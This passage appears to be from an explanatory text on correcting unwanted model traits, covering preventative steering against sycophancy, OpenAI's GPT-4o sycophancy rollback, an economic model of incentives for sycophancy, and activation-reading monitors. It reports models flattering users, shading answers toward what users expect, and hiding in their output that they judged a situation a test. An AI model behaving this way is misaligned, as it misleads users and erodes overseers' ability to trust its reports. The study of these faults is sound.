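Suppose the training examples show a sycophancy level of 10 and the model starts at 2. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights until the model reached 10. If the vector adds 8 during training, the model already matches the examples, so the weights don't have to become more sycophantic. When the vector is removed after training, the model returns to 2. If the vector adds only 5, the weights learn the remaining 3, and the finished model ends up at 5. The effects may not add up this neatly in real networks, but the example shows why the vector's strength matters.

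*Inoculation Adapters* describes a related method, concept ablation fine-tuning, in which the developer projects out the directions for an unwanted concept during training so that the model can't use them to match the examples. Preventative steering instead adds a vector for the trait during training, so the model doesn't need to learn the trait to match the examples. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), which studied how this steering protects a model, adds the vector at every token, normally with a strength of 2.

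In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested the method on two traits, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). Fine-tuning on examples of a trait raised its measured expression from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows how much of the trait remained when they added the vector at a strength of 3 during the same fine-tuning.

| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
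|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

The method prevented some of the damage, but in every case except sycophancy in Llama (five of six), the model ended up with more of the trait than any original model had shown. The method preserved general ability. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength increased, and the text stayed coherent.

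Those two checks would have missed a change in how the models responded to harmful requests. Tang and colleagues measured this with several benchmarks, including HarmBench, which measures how often a model complies with attempts to get harmful material. Steering against hallucination cut the compliance rate from 61% to 22% in Llama and from 91% to 6% in the larger Qwen model, a much bigger effect than it had on hallucination. The fine-tuning examples had apparently made the models less likely to refuse, and steering may have counteracted this.

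With sycophancy, the changes were smaller and inconsistent. Llama's compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on HarmBench, but its compliance with unsafe requests on another benchmark, XSTest, fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. The larger Qwen model's compliance rose from 42% to 59% on XSTest but did not change overall on HarmBench. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller shifts may be noise. The large shifts show that developers should test refusals on more than one benchmark.

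Tang and colleagues also tried ordinary steering after training, which brought both traits below 6% in nearly every case. But they applied it to the original models, which already had little of either trait, so the result is not evidence that steering after training works better.

### Restoring an earlier model

Sometimes a developer can fix a fault without knowing anything about its mechanism. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*), so a fault that affected even 1% of them would have reached 5 million people.

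OpenAI's standard tests had looked good before release, covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Users also seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions. But no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because users' reactions were positive.

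An A/B test measures a property of many outputs, but this one measured approval, which flattery can raise, so a larger trial would only have estimated the wrong quantity more precisely. Each expert tester saw too few conversations to estimate a rate, but could notice a change that nobody had thought to measure. OpenAI has since said it will give the testers' judgements more weight and include sycophancy tests in its release process.

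The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that the main reward gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while a reward based on approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the two rewards are added with equal weight, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.7 to 1.5.

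| Weight on approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Suppose two changes each put a weight of 0.2 on approval. The honest reply still scores higher than the flattering one when a developer tests either change alone, but lower when both are applied, so the developer would find no faulty component in either change.

OpenAI first edited the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation, which it says reduced much of the harm quickly. The next day it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Restoring an old version works however the fault is distributed inside the network, and its effects are predictable because people have already used that version. But users lose whatever the update improved, and it can't fix a bias that every version has had. OpenAI also described the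 restored model only as more balanced, so it may still have been somewhat sycophantic.

### When the incentive lies outside the model

*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) presents an economic model in which nobody rewards agreement, but a company can still benefit from a sycophantic AI because of how users check its answers. This is a reason to doubt the suggestion in OpenAI's account that sycophancy would disappear if companies stopped rewarding models for pleasing people.

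Suppose a user expects a house to be worth $300,000 and asks an AI model for an estimate. The company has advertised the model as very accurate, but the user doesn't know how accurate it is about houses. A more accurate model has better evidence, so it relies less on the prior expectation and its answers tend to be further from $300,000. An answer far from $300,000 therefore looks like a sign of accuracy. The company wants the model to seem as reliable as advertised, so it has a reason to make the model give estimates further from $300,000 than the evidence supports.

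Let β be the weight that a model gives to its own evidence rather than to the prior expectation, with β_H for a model as good as advertised and β_L for the actual model on this subject. If users check every answer with the same probability a, the best policy multiplies each departure from the expectation by a factor k that solves

1/k − (β_L/β_H)k = aβ_L/(1 − β_H) × (k − 1)

With β_L = 0.3 and β_H = 0.97, and an honest estimate of $320,000, the results are:

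| Share of answers checked | k | Reported estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.80 | $336,000 |
| 25% | 1.19 | $323,800 |
| 100% | 1.06 | $321,200 |

More checking reduces the exaggeration but never removes it. Its direction can change, however, if users check only the answers that surprise them. A model whose mistakes a check would expose then benefits from giving answers close to what the user expects, because those get less scrutiny.

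The reason is easiest to see when the advertised model is almost perfect. The company then wants to minimise

probability of a check × (remaining uncertainty + distortion²)

Suppose the remaining uncertainty is 1, the honest answer is 2 units from the user's expectation, and the user checks with probability 0.2 + 0.1 × distance. The expected penalty for an honest report is 0.4 × 1, or 0.400. For a report at 1.9 it is 0.39 × 1.01, or about 0.394, so shading the answer slightly towards the user's view lowers the penalty. For a report at 1.5 it is 0.35 × 1.25, or about 0.438, which is worse than reporting honestly. In a numerical example with the same values of β as in the table, where the probability of a check rises from zero towards 25% as answers become more surprising, the best policy is sycophantic for about 85% of the model's assessments.

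This theoretical result assumes that the company chooses a reporting policy in advance, that users know the policy, and that they judge each answer by the laws of probability. Real users don't reason this precisely, and Cheng and Reshidi don't estimate how much of the sycophancy in existing models arises in this way. OpenAI had a more direct explanation for the GPT-4o case. But researchers could test the theory's prediction that, for a given level of advertised accuracy, sycophancy should fade on subjects where the model is nearly as accurate as advertised and on those where it has very little knowledge.

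If the incentive is real, deleting weights from one release wouldn't remove it, and a company that trains its next model to look reliable could bring the sycophancy back. Asking users to check everything wouldn't make the model honest either, because exaggerating would then be the best policy.

### What laboratories use now

Leading laboratories increasingly use knowledge of a model's internals to find and explain faults. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on breaking networks down into understandable parts. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and investigating the causes of unwanted behaviour. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a similar change at Google DeepMind, from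 ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly.

Part of Anthropic's reason is that newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey's example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. The hiring study had already shown that a model's written reasoning can leave out what changed its decision.

One newer tool translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. If the second copy succeeds, the description must have preserved much of the information in the activation. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found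 cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The descriptions also revealed traits that a model had inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation.

A tool like this could show a developer that a hiring model has inferred an applicant's race from the name of a college. It wouldn't show whether or how much the inference changes decisions, so the developer would still have to compare decisions across many applications. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, because models' written reasoning may reveal less and less.

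| Fault | Intervention | Evidence | Main side effect or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Steering scaled to the input | Bias score fell from 0.65 to 0.02 in one model and to 0.32 in another (Cyberey and colleagues) | Needs a new zero point for new kinds of prompt |
| Stereotyped answers | Steering when a detector fires | BBQ accuracy rose from 71% to 90% in Llama-3-8B (Li and colleagues) | Little effect on that model's free text |
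| Unbalanced pictures | Editing a concept towards a target ratio | Gandikota and colleagues adjusted the mix without retraining | Variety can appear where the prompt rules it out |
| Answers too alike | Preferring good but rare answers in training | Story diversity rose by about 75% (Lanchantin and colleagues) | Can reward odd answers if the quality score is poor |
| Sycophancy learned from examples | Preventative steering | 28 to 76% remained, depending on the model (Tang and colleagues) | Changes how models respond to harmful requests |
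| Sycophancy after an update | Restoring the earlier model | GPT-4o rollback took about 24 hours (OpenAI) | Loses the update's improvements |
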